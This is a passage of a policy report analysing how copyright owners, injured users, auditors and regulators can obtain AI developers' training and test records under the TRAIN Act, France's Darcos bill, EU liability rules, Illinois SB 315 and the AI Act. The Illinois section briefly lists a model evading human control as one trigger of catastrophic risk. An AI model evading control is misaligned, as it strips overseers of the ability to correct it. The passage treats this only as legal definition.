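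The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the official template, they have to list only the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. Smaller companies can list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer scraped two million domains, it could leave out 1.8 million, probably including most songwriters' personal websites.

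European owners can also "opt out" by reserving their rights, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. But they cannot check whether a developer respected the notice, according to Maurel (2026) in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, the French National Assembly's committee report on the Darcos bill.

### The TRAIN Act

The TRAIN Act is before both chambers of Congress, as S. 2455 in the Senate and H.R. 7209 in the House. The House text, Dean's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), would let a copyright owner demand training records without first suing.

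The owner would file a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration with the clerk of any federal district court. The declaration must state a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer used at least one of the owner's works to train a generative AI model. The owner must also swear that they are seeking the records to find out whether this happened and will use them only to protect their rights.

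If the paperwork is in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena promptly. At this stage, no judge considers whether the belief is reasonable or the demand proportional. The developer must then promptly hand over copies of the owner's works that it used, or records that identify them "with certainty". The bill also covers companies that fine-tune someone else's model or assemble training datasets for others.

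The owner can ask only about their own works and cannot share the records without authorization or consent. A court can sanction an owner who requests a subpoena in bad faith, following the Rule 11(c) procedure for improper court filings. Bad faith would be hard to prove because many people sincerely believe that AI companies have copied everything online.

If the developer does not comply with the subpoena, the court presumes that the developer copied the work unless the developer proves otherwise. The ordinary subpoena rules also apply, so a developer that ignores a subpoena risks contempt. A developer can also object under those rules that a search would be too burdensome or expose trade secrets. The bill does not specify whether a developer that objects on time has failed to comply. A judge would probably rule on the objection before applying the presumption, and that ruling could take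 months.

The law firm AGG's *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle* reported in 2026 that the House bill, introduced in January, was in committee. Neither chamber appears to have voted on its version since then. Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes one.

### The older piracy subpoena

Much of the TRAIN Act's procedure comes from section 512(h) of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 to help copyright owners identify people who post pirated material online. Under both laws, the owner files a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration, and a clerk issues the subpoena without a lawsuit. A section 512(h) subpoena requires an internet service provider to identify the alleged infringer.

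Section 512(h) demands more from the copyright owner at the start than the TRAIN Act does. The request must include a notice identifying the work and the infringing material, such as a file on a particular web page. An owner seeking training records cannot identify the copy, so the TRAIN Act allows a request based on a belief that it exists. But the developer then has much more work to do, since it may have to search an entire dataset, while a service provider responding under Section 512(h) may need to look up only one account.

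Section 512(h) also has no presumption against a provider that refuses to comply. In the early 2000s, record companies used it to identify people who shared songs, until a federal appeals court ruled in *RIAA v. Verizon* (2003) that it did not apply to companies that only carried their customers' internet traffic. Developers would probably contest the TRAIN Act's reach in a similar way, for example by disputing who "supervises" the assembly of a dataset.

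### The Darcos bill

Darcos introduced her bill in December 2025, after government-led talks between AI companies and copyright owners failed. The Senate passed it unanimously on April 8, 2026. Under the bill, as translated by Norton Rose Fulbright, a court in a civil case would presume that a developer had used a work if "an indication relating to the development or deployment" of its AI system, or to the system's output, "makes such use plausible". The developer could then prove that it had not used the work. The rule would apply to cases already in progress.

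The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises on proposed laws, reviewed the bill in March. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) concluded that the bill was compatible with the French constitution and that France could adopt it without waiting for the EU. EU law determines what counts as copyright infringement, but it generally lets each country set its own rules of evidence. The Conseil recommended limiting the presumption to civil cases and applying it both to companies that make models and to those that build products on them. The Senate adopted both changes.

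According to the opinion, a single indication is enough, and it could come from the system's output, a technical report, a scientific article, the developer's public statements or facts that emerged in foreign discovery. A French publisher could therefore cite evidence from American copyright suits against OpenAI or Meta, although protective orders would keep much of it confidential.

To rebut the presumption, the developer could produce its own records or ask the judge to appoint an expert to examine the data under trade secret protection. Dreyfus suggests that a developer could also rebut it by showing that it had a license or that a copyright exception applied. The Conseil d'État treats licenses and exceptions as separate from the question of whether the developer used the work, since a developer with a license has still used it.

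### What happened in the National Assembly

There are conflicting reports about the Darcos bill. ActuIA published *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly* after party leaders decided on May 12 to leave the bill off one June agenda. The Assembly's file, *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), shows that the culture committee adopted the Senate's text unchanged. The committee's text is dated June 2.

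The bill returned to the agenda for June 11, but lawmakers ran out of time. In its statement *IA* (2026), the performers' rights society Adami accuses President Macron's party of obstruction for proposing more than 100 amendments to the one-article bill.

The Socialist group then put the bill on the agenda for November 19, a day when the group chose the bills for debate. The culture committee backed a compromise amendment the day before, according to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026). The far-right National Rally responded with a series of changes to it, which Burnod describes as another attempt to slow the bill down. Time ran out again, as Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reports, so the full Assembly has neither passed nor rejected the bill. If it passes a different text from the Senate's, the bill will return to the Senate.

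### One songwriter's claim under both bills

| | TRAIN Act | Darcos bill |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner needs first | A sworn good-faith belief | A civil lawsuit and evidence that makes use plausible |
| What triggers the presumption | The developer does not comply with a subpoena | The owner's evidence |
| What the court presumes | The developer copied the work | The developer used the work |
| What the owner can see | Copies or records of the owner's works | What the developer submits or a court expert reports |

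Suppose Inès, a songwriter, owns the words and music of 60 songs. She asks an AI music generator for a sad folk song about a lighthouse, and 22 of the 24 words in the song's chorus match the words of one of her own songs.

Under the TRAIN Act, Inès can request a subpoena covering all 60 songs. The developer might find 12 of them in its training data and hand over the records, and she would learn about 11 songs she had no other reason to suspect. If it ignores the subpoena, she can sue and use the presumption for any of the 60, but she still won't know which ones it copied.

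The developer might also reply that it found none of her songs. The bill does not require it to swear to this, describe its search or let anyone check the result. Inès could ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and the matching chorus would support her request, but she would be arguing about a dataset that only the developer has seen.

Under the Darcos bill, Inès would sue in France and submit the chorus, along with her prompt and the date. The 22-word match makes it plausible that the developer used the song, so the developer would have to prove that it had not. But the chorus is weak evidence about her other 59 songs, unless she can show, for instance, that the developer copied a lyrics website that published them all.

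The bills also have different effects if the developer has deleted its dataset. It could argue that it had complied with an American subpoena because it had nothing left to produce. A French court would already have presumed use from the chorus, and the developer would no longer have its best evidence against that presumption. The Darcos bill therefore gives developers a much stronger reason to keep training records.

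### Proving that a work was not used

Developers object that they cannot prove a negative. The lawyer Alexandre Rudoni correctly argues in *Présomption d'utilisation* (Journal du Net, 2026) that nobody could show that a given work was absent from a model's billions of parameters, but a developer would search the training data instead.

A search of the training data can still miss copies, as the newspapers suing OpenAI found. Songs are harder to search for than articles. Inès owns the composition, so a stranger's live cover with the wrong title would count as a copy of her work, but a search for her name or for an exact audio match would miss it.

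But a court does not need certainty. Suppose the chorus makes it 80 percent likely that the developer used the song, and a search would find the song 90 percent of the time if it was there. If the search finds nothing, the probability of use falls to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2} \approx 0.29$$

If the search would find the song only half the time when it is in the data, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that the song is there only to 67 percent. The developer should therefore have to show how well its search works, for example by testing it on songs known to be in the data.

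The developer may be able to rebut the presumption with other records, without a full search. It could show that it collected its data before Inès released the song, or that it trained only on a licensed catalog that did not include her. In June 2026 the lawmaker Guillaume Kasbarian proposed stating in the bill that technical, organizational or contractual evidence could rebut the presumption (*Amendement N°48*). This would address part of Rudoni's objection and weaken copyright owners' position only slightly.

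Maurel replies that developers choose their data and are responsible for recording where it came from. This is a fair demand for future models. It is harsher on a company that built its dataset years ago, when nothing required it to list its sources, especially because the bill would apply to pending cases.

Rudoni also asks why France needs a presumption when a claimant can already ask the judge to appoint an expert. One answer is that French judges have traditionally refused to order an investigation just to make up for a claimant's lack of evidence. With a presumption, the developer would have its own reason to ask for an expert.

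### Copying that may be legal

Even if Inès proves the developer used her song, she may lose. In the United States, the developer can argue fair use. AGG notes that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* a federal judge called AI training "exceedingly" transformative, which favored the developer. But another judge rejected the defense in a case against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a competing search tool. An appeals court agreed in September 2026 but distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

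AGG therefore considers the TRAIN Act's penalty weak. If a developer expects to win on fair use 70 percent of the time, its chance of losing if it withholds its records (*r* in the incentive formula) is at most 30 percent, even with copying presumed. The bill's presumption would also be easy to rebut, since Rule 301 normally requires only some contrary evidence.

How a developer obtained a song may matter more than whether it trained a model on the song. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion even though the judge in *Bartz* had found the training itself to be fair use. Yet the TRAIN Act would let a developer list the works it used without revealing their source. The Act's subpoena would be much more useful if developers had to disclose where and when they got each copy.

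In the EU, developers rely on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. It covers commercial use, but the developer must have had lawful access to the work, and the owner must not have reserved the right to mine it. The use must not interfere with the work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. If the developer copied Inès's song from a lawful website in 2022 and she reserved her rights in 2024, the exception might protect the developer. It should not apply if the developer copied the song from a pirate site.

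How far the exception covers generative AI is also unsettled. A Hungarian court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in 2025, in a case about a chatbot and press articles, and Maurel expected a ruling in early 2027. The Darcos bill leaves all this to the judge. It also does not address where the copying took place, so a developer that trained its model in the United States could argue that French copyright law does not cover the training.

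### Objections from industry and replies from copyright owners

Rudoni warns of "copyright trolling", in which people bring many weak claims to extract settlements. He fears that almost any output could trigger the presumption, because works in the same genre always resemble one another. Maurel's report partly supports him by suggesting that imitating an artist's style could be enough to trigger it. But copyright does not protect style, and images that look like a Studio Ghibli film could come from fan art or from an artist's description. Dreyfus reasonably expects courts to look for something more specific, such as a copied passage or a watermark.

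Maurel answers that lawsuits are expensive and that copyright owners have far less money than the large AI companies. That is true of a lone songwriter, but less so of a collecting society that represents thousands of songwriters. He also expects the presumption to encourage developers to buy licenses before anyone sues. He reports that such licensing deals are almost nonexistent in France outside the press.

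Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, opposes the bill on grounds of competitiveness and technological sovereignty and prefers a tax, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). A tax could fund payments to artists without disputes over individual works, but it would give nobody a reason to open training records. Technology companies have also warned that some models could be withdrawn from France, but they did not say which ones, according to Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026).

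On the other side, 81 French cultural and media organizations called for a vote in May. Music Business Worldwide's *A bill in France would force AI firms to prove they didn't* quotes their complaint about the "generalized plundering" of one industry by another. The organizations argue that the presumption would correct an imbalance of power and bring AI companies into negotiations.

Some proposed amendments would have changed the bill a great deal. *Amendement N°AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) would have required several serious indications that agree with one another. This would have reduced weak claims, but it could have excluded an owner with one very good piece of evidence, such as Inès's chorus. *Amendement N°69* (Kasbarian, 2026) would have removed the presumption where a developer relied on the text-and-data-mining exception. Developers generally rely on that exception, so the amendment would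 have left little of the bill.

The committee rejected a proposal to exempt developers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties (Bothorel, *Amendement N°AC9*, 2026). Rewarding transparency is sensible, but a developer could qualify by publishing a summary that omits most of the websites it scraped. The European Parliament proposed a better version in a March 2026 resolution, which called for an EU-wide presumption against developers that are not fully transparent about the protected works they use. A developer could avoid this presumption by publishing a complete list of those works.

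### What an independent auditor could see

A researcher could not use either bill to find out how much of a dataset came from pirate sites. Under the TRAIN Act, only copyright owners and their representatives can request records, and a confidentiality rule would require an owner to get permission before sharing them with a researcher. The rule would also prevent owners who got records from the same developer from freely combining what they received. A French court's expert might examine the whole dataset but would report only on the works in dispute.

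## How time limits affect what developers keep and disclose

The rules described so far help only if a claimant acts in time and the records still exist. Limitation and expiry periods determine how long someone has to sue. A retention period determines how long a developer must keep its records, and a response deadline determines how soon it must answer a demand for them. Lawmakers have usually set these periods separately, so the evidence needed to prove a claim can be gone before the time to sue runs out.

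### Three years from knowledge, ten from release

The European Union's new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives an injured person three years to sue. Under Article 16, this period starts when the person knows, or reasonably should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The three years have not started for someone who knows that a chatbot played a part in an injury but has no reason to think it was defective.

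A developer that keeps its test results secret may therefore be open to lawsuits for longer, because users have less reason to suspect a defect and the three-year period may not start. If it publishes the results, it can argue that injured users should have known about the defect from that day. Courts may not expect ordinary people to read a system card, but a direct warning to users would make that argument much stronger.

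Article 17 adds an expiry period of ten years from the product's release, regardless of what the injured person knew. The period is 25 years if the person could not sue in time because a personal injury was latent (slow to show symptoms). The longer period might cover a cancer that appears 15 years after faulty software miscalculated a radiation dose, but it would not cover a burn that appeared immediately, even if the victim had no way of knowing for 15 years that software had caused it.

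The ten-year period keeps running even while a developer hides a defect. The directive has no exception for concealment, and its general ban on stricter national rules probably stops member states from adding one. Suppose a user is injured five years before the period expires, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that someone reveals the damaging test results. The developer then has a 59 percent chance of reaching the expiry date without the results being revealed.

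In March 2026 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ten-year limit in the 1985 directive, which has no 25-year extension. The case concerned a French woman, LF, who received a Sanofi Pasteur vaccine in 2003. She developed symptoms from 2004 and was diagnosed in 2008, but did not sue until 2020. Advocate General Medina, an adviser to the court, had argued that an unconditional ten-year limit violates the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when an injury worsens over time (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Liability for Vaccines*, 2025).

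The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026) reports a ruling that the three-year period for bringing a claim starts once the damage has definitively become apparent and the injured person should know of the defect and the producer, even if the illness has not stabilized. By the same reasoning, someone with a psychiatric illness linked to a chatbot could lose the claim by waiting to see whether they recover.

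The ruling also matters for older models such as GPT-4o. If the 1985 directive covers software at all, European claims over the May 2024 version would end in May 2034, even for latent injuries.

An injured person may instead be able to sue for fault under national law, because the court confirmed that the 1985 directive does not prevent such claims. Dilworth (2026), in *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*, expects the same to hold under the new directive. In Germany, a fault-based claim for personal injury can be brought for up to 30 years. But the new directive's disclosure orders and presumptions do not apply to such claims, so the claimant would have to rely on ordinary German procedure to obtain the records.

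A claimant can stop the ten-year period by suing. Linklaters' *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a request for a declaration can be enough, which could help someone who does not yet know how serious the injury will be. However, the directive's recitals leave disclosure in declaratory cases to national law, so such a claimant may still not see the records.

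### When an update restarts the ten years

A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. For AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the Act's definition of "substantial modification" should apply. Under that definition, a change is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

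CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies this definition to several examples. CERRE is a European research center, and members including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appears. In one example, a developer recalibrates a hospital program that scores surgical risk, using data on newer patients and following a plan it declared in advance. This is probably not a substantial modification. But other programs that rely on those scores could become less accurate, so patients might face a new risk even though the ten-year period had not restarted for any product.

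Retraining on fresh data of the same kind is harder to classify if it makes a system less accurate for some groups. Replacing the general-purpose model inside a product with a newer one is also hard to classify without knowing what the original assessment covered. CERRE noted in June 2026 that EU officials were still preparing guidelines on these questions.

Most chatbots are not high-risk and have no conformity assessment to compare a change with, so the directive's general test would apply. Retraining that slightly improves a chatbot's answers would probably not restart the period, but adding an unforeseen ability to send emails and spend users' money probably would.

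A system that keeps learning after release may change substantially without any obvious date on which the ten-year limit should restart. The two sides would need a detailed version history to argue for a particular date.

If another company fine-tunes the model and changes it substantially outside the original developer's control, that company counts as a manufacturer, and the modified product gets its own ten-year time limit. A claimant who sues that company can ask for the evidence it holds, but the company may never have had the original developer's test results.

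British law has the same ten-year limit, called the "long-stop", and the same uncertainty. APIL, an association of injury lawyers, has asked whether the period runs from the original software or from a later update. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) also raised the issue of software that its maker keeps updating. In October 2026 the Commission provisionally proposed restarting the period after a producer substantially modifies a product and allowing 25 years for latent harm.

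### Discovery rules, concealment and repose in the United States

American states set their own limitation periods. California generally allows two years for a personal injury claim. Many states delay the start of the period based on when the claimant discovers the facts. This is called the "discovery rule", and it is unrelated to demands for documents.

In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), Brandi Fox sued her surgeon after complications from a gastric bypass. More than two years after the operation, the surgeon testified in a deposition that a stapler might have malfunctioned. California's supreme court held that the time limit for suing the stapler's manufacturer did not start running until a reasonable investigation would have given Fox reason to suspect the product. A patient who sues a hospital over a missed tumor might likewise learn from the hospital's records that an AI program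 had read the scan.

California's supreme court held in *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988) that the limitation period runs against a claimant who suspects wrongdoing, even if they do not know which company is responsible. But the EU's three-year period does not start until the claimant should know who is liable. The difference could matter to someone injured by an app that does not reveal whose model it uses.

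Courts can also pause a limitation period (called tolling) if the defendant hid the facts. The leading case is *Bailey v. Glover* (1874), in which a bankrupt man transferred his property to relatives and concealed it from his creditors. The creditors' representative sued after the two-year limit. The Supreme Court allowed the claim, holding that the two years did not start until the representative discovered the fraud, provided he had not been careless in failing to find it sooner.

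An AI developer that conceals test results could likewise extend the time a user has to sue. Suppose a chatbot injures a user in 2028, and she asks the developer whether its tests had found similar failures. The developer falsely says no, and a former employee tells her the truth in 2033. Under a two-year limit, a judge who found fraudulent concealment could let her sue until 2035.

Her argument would be weaker if the developer had simply never published the results. Many courts treat silence as concealment only when the defendant had a duty to speak. A statute that requires developers to publish their test results could create that duty, and so might give plaintiffs more time to sue a developer that ignores it.

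A statute of repose is the American version of an expiry period. Many states, including California, have no general statute of repose for products. Where one exists, tolling usually does not extend it. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), CTS had sold the site of a former electronics plant in North Carolina in 1987. The state's ten-year statute of repose ended the landowners' claims in 1997, but they did not learn until 2009 that chemicals from the plant had contaminated their well water. The Supreme Court held that a federal law delaying the start of limitation periods for pollution claims did not affect statutes of repose.

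Some time limits have exceptions for concealment. Florida's 12-year repose period for products pauses while a manufacturer's senior people actually know of the defect and take steps to conceal it. A 1994 federal law ends most claims over small aircraft after 18 years, but not if the manufacturer knowingly withheld required safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration and that information is causally related to the accident. An AI developer's release memos could be decisive under a rule like Florida's, because they may show which executives knew of a defect.

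### A claim that outlasts the records

Suppose a developer releases a home-repair assistant in January 2027, and Karl, who lives in Germany, buys a copy that month. It runs on his tablet without an internet connection. The developer retires the model in 2029, but Karl's copy still works. In June 2032 it tells him that a cable is safe to touch, and he suffers severe burns. He blames the old wiring in his house until March 2034, when a newspaper reports that the assistant misreads a common type of wiring diagram.

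| Date | Event | Karl's claim under the EU directive | Test records under a six-year retention rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Release and purchase | Ten-year expiry period starts | Developer must keep them |
| 2029 | Developer retires the model | No injury yet | Developer must keep them |
| June 2032 | Karl is injured | He can sue, but does not know of the defect | Developer must keep them |
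| January 2033 | Six years since release | Still open | Developer may delete them |
| March 2034 | Karl learns the cause | Three-year limitation period starts | May already be gone |
| January 2037 | Ten years since release | Ends unless he has sued | May already be gone |

The three years would run until March 2037, but the expiry period ends the claim two months earlier. From January 2033 to January 2037, Karl can sue, but the developer may delete the records if it has no reason to expect a lawsuit. The developer might also argue that Karl should have investigated the assistant in 2032. If a court agreed, his deadline would be June 2035.

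The example combines EU law, under which Karl's claim arises, with the six-year rule from the Future of Life Institute's model bill for American states. The EU directive sets no general retention period, so in a real German case the developer might have deleted its records even sooner.

Unlike most users, Karl still has a working copy that an expert can test. Since the directive does not require fault, repeated errors on the same wiring diagram might be enough to prove the defect. If the assistant had run on the developer's servers, he might have neither the model nor the test results.

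Deletion can also hurt the developer, which may need its records to rebut a presumption. Product Law Perspective (2026) therefore advises companies to build the three-year, ten-year and 25-year periods into their record keeping, and Mondaq's *Product Liability Directive* makes a similar point about document retention policies. A developer thus has a good reason to keep favorable tests, but much less reason to keep a report that would lose it the case.

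### Tolling until the developer opens its records

A legislature could encourage developers to open their records early by pausing the time limit for suing until they do. Existing law does this only in part. The EU directive lets national law decide when the three-year period pauses, and German law pauses limitation periods while the two sides negotiate, but such a pause does not extend the ten-year expiry period. The Florida and aircraft rules allow claims after the usual outer limit, but only if the claimant can show what the company knew and hid.

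A stronger rule would stop the expiry period when a claimant requests specific records and restart it when the developer provides them. The developer would then gain nothing by delaying, and the claimant would not have to prove bad intent. No AI statute appears to contain such a rule.

A rule that pauses the limitation period until a developer has produced its records would need a clear end point. Otherwise a claimant could keep a case open indefinitely by insisting that one file was still missing, and a developer that had honestly lost the file could never restart the period. A neutral expert could certify that the response was complete, and an outer limit of 25 years could apply even without that certification.

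The rule would also not help people like Karl before 2034, because they do not know they have anything to request. To help them, the period could start only when the developer deposits its test results with an independent auditor. This is a larger change, but in return for giving access, the developer would get a definite date on which its liability ends.

### Keeping records as long as claims can last

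Some existing rules come close to matching the time developers must keep records to the expiry period. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after release, but it gives regulators, not claimants, the right to see it. The minimum for automatically generated logs is only six months. CERRE notes that the high-risk duties will not apply until late 2027 or 2028. Illinois has enacted a retention rule in its audit law, while the model bill's six-year rule is still a proposal.

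Keeping records for ten years from first release may still not be long enough. Each copy sold for use on a customer's own device arguably has its own release date, so if Karl had bought one of the last copies in December 2028, his claim could have lasted until December 2038. EU medical device law deals with this by requiring manufacturers to keep their documentation for at least ten years after the last device reaches the market. A similar rule for AI models could count the years from the last sale or substantial modification.

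At the price assumed earlier, storing a two-terabyte model for 25 years would cost about $12,000. Running it after that time might be harder, because the necessary chips and software may no longer be available.

A 25-year rule for every product would still be excessive. Most injuries caused by a chatbot's advice appear quickly, while software that sets radiation doses or designs medicines can cause harm that takes decades to emerge. Legislators could reserve the longest retention period for products of that kind.

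### Response deadlines with automatic consequences

The third design sets a deadline for answering and a consequence that takes effect without a further ruling. In U.S. federal courts, for example, Rule 36 treats a statement as admitted if the party asked to admit it does not answer or object within 30 days, though a judge can later allow the party to withdraw the admission. In California, a party that misses the deadline for responding to a demand for documents waives its objections, including those based on privilege, unless the judge grants relief.

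These rules penalize developers for not responding, but do little to prevent them from delaying. A developer can object on the last day and then spend years arguing. UnitedHealth also faced a 30-day deadline, yet the plaintiffs in *Lokken* waited more than two years for many of its records.

The EU directive has one automatic deadline, in Article 8. If an injured person cannot identify a liable company based in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within one month becomes liable. The penalty works because the distributor can easily find the answer and has nothing to gain by staying silent.

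Article 9, on disclosure of evidence, sets no deadline for a response. A judge must therefore decide when a developer has taken so long that it "fails to disclose", and the presumption of defect has no fixed starting point. The TRAIN Act has a similar weakness because it requires a developer to answer a subpoena "promptly" without defining the word.

A judge could fix this in an individual case by setting a deadline in the disclosure order and warning that the presumption will apply if the developer misses it. Legislators could make this the default, for example with a deadline of 60 days after the order unless the judge extends it for good cause. The developer could still contest a demand that is too broad, because the time would run from the order.

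A strict deadline can also lead to bad disclosure, such as OpenAI's unusable first delivery of ChatGPT logs. The rule should therefore require the developer to list the records it has, perhaps within 30 days, and then hand over usable copies. A list takes little work to make, and the claimant can also use it to see which records the developer must not delete.

### The case for finality

Companies have good reasons to want their liability to end at a fixed date. According to the directive's recitals, products age and safety standards rise, so it would be unreasonable to hold manufacturers liable forever. Linklaters reports that the Court of Justice also accepted that strict liability burdens manufacturers more than traditional rules do, and that the law must limit this burden to avoid holding back new technology.

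These concerns apply strongly to AI because testing methods change quickly. A judge in 2037 would have to decide what level of safety people were entitled to expect from a model in 2027, perhaps after its testers had left and the company had changed owners. Insurers would also have to price claims that might not arrive for decades, and a small developer might struggle to buy such cover at all.

Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) responds that fading memories and missing documents are manageable, citing modern record keeping, proportionate disclosure and British courts' experience with other injuries that take decades to appear. It also estimates that British lawyers turn away hundreds, if not thousands, of otherwise good claims every year because of the ten-year long-stop. That estimate comes from the claimants' side and mainly concerns medicines, so it is weak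 evidence about AI.

The argument from record keeping also depends on the records still existing. If a developer has lawfully deleted them, a late trial may be unfair to both sides. Giving claims longer to expire, without also requiring developers to keep records longer, would lead to more such trials.

Ten years therefore seems a reasonable limit for claims against a developer that disclosed its test results from the start, with the longer period reserved for latent injuries. There is much less reason to protect a developer that hid a known defect, because its secrecy delayed the claim. Florida's exception reflects this distinction, but the claimant still has to prove the concealment, possibly more than a decade later, with whatever records the developer has kept.

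## Audits required by statute and regulators' demands for records

Illinois has passed the first American law that requires large AI developers to hire outside auditors. The European Union can by law demand records and test models itself. Both laws lead to documents that a claimant can ask for in court, although neither law itself lets an injured person see the records.

### Which developers Illinois covers

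Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on July 6, 2026, after the Senate passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual audit as SB 315's main addition to these requirements.

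The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as companies that have trained a general model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts toward the 10²⁶ threshold.

From January 1, 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must also hire an auditor every year to check its compliance. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

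The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The Raines' allegations about self-harm safeguards fall outside this definition. Even if a chatbot harmed hundreds of users in separate conversations, no single incident would reach the threshold.

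### What the auditor checks and sees

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports, but does not certify that a model is safe. If the developer promises in its framework to test for help with biological weapons before every release, the auditor can check whether it did. But the developer writes the framework and sets its own risk thresholds, so a company with lenient thresholds could pass easily.

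The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. To confirm that a test took place, an auditor could reasonably ask for the test plan, the results and the release decision. The Act does not mention access to the model. An auditor who wanted to rerun a test could argue that access was necessary, and the developer could reply that a compliance audit needs only the records. Auditors will probably have little reason to ask for training datasets.

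Developers can also require the auditor to work on their premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and keeping materials to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In *Pickett*, a court rejected terms that limited the defense's expert to handwritten notes, among other burdens. Under the Illinois Act, a developer could try to forbid even handwritten notes, and the auditor has no way to object before a judge.

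But a complete ban on notes would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which normally require written evidence for each conclusion, and must describe the methods used and the information reviewed. An auditor who could not meet these requirements would have good reason to refuse to sign the report.

### What other people can read

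The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

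The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Officials can request access, but the text applies the same redactions, so the developer largely decides what its regulator reads.

The Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from Illinois's public-records law if the state obtains them, so legislators evidently expected officials to get some unredacted material anyway. A developer might hand over such material voluntarily, or the attorney general might get it through discovery after suing.

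The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. For a model retired in 2030, that means until 2035. The Act has no matching rule for the test results behind the report. Someone who sues in 2034 might get a report showing that a test took place, but find that the developer has deleted the results.

### If the developer refuses access

The Act does not give auditors the right to sue for necessary records they cannot get. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.01 percent of that revenue.

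The Act's list of violations includes failing to have the required audit, publishing a defective report and breaking the company's own framework. It does not separately mention refusing access, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the Act requires. That argument seems sound, but no court can test it before 2028.

The auditor can put some pressure on the developer through the report. The duty to grant access is one of the requirements the auditor checks, so the report should list a serious refusal among the deviations. The developer could redact that passage only for one of the permitted reasons, which do not include avoiding embarrassment. Employees who work on serious safety risks can also report violations to the attorney general, and the Act protects them from retaliation.

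The Act expressly bars private lawsuits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's law does the same. In California, too, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, but the state's law does not expressly bar private lawsuits, and it lets employees sue over retaliation.

### What the European Union can demand

The AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Office can request documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

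These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's availability and fine its developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or denying access for an evaluation. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, 300 times Illinois's first penalty.

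An expert appointed by the AI Office also works for the regulator, not the developer. The Act's stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must evaluate and secure these models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. It asked more than 30 providers how they protect models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after release (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties. Separately, the Commission pressed developers that had not published summaries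 of their training data.

### The summer's agent incidents

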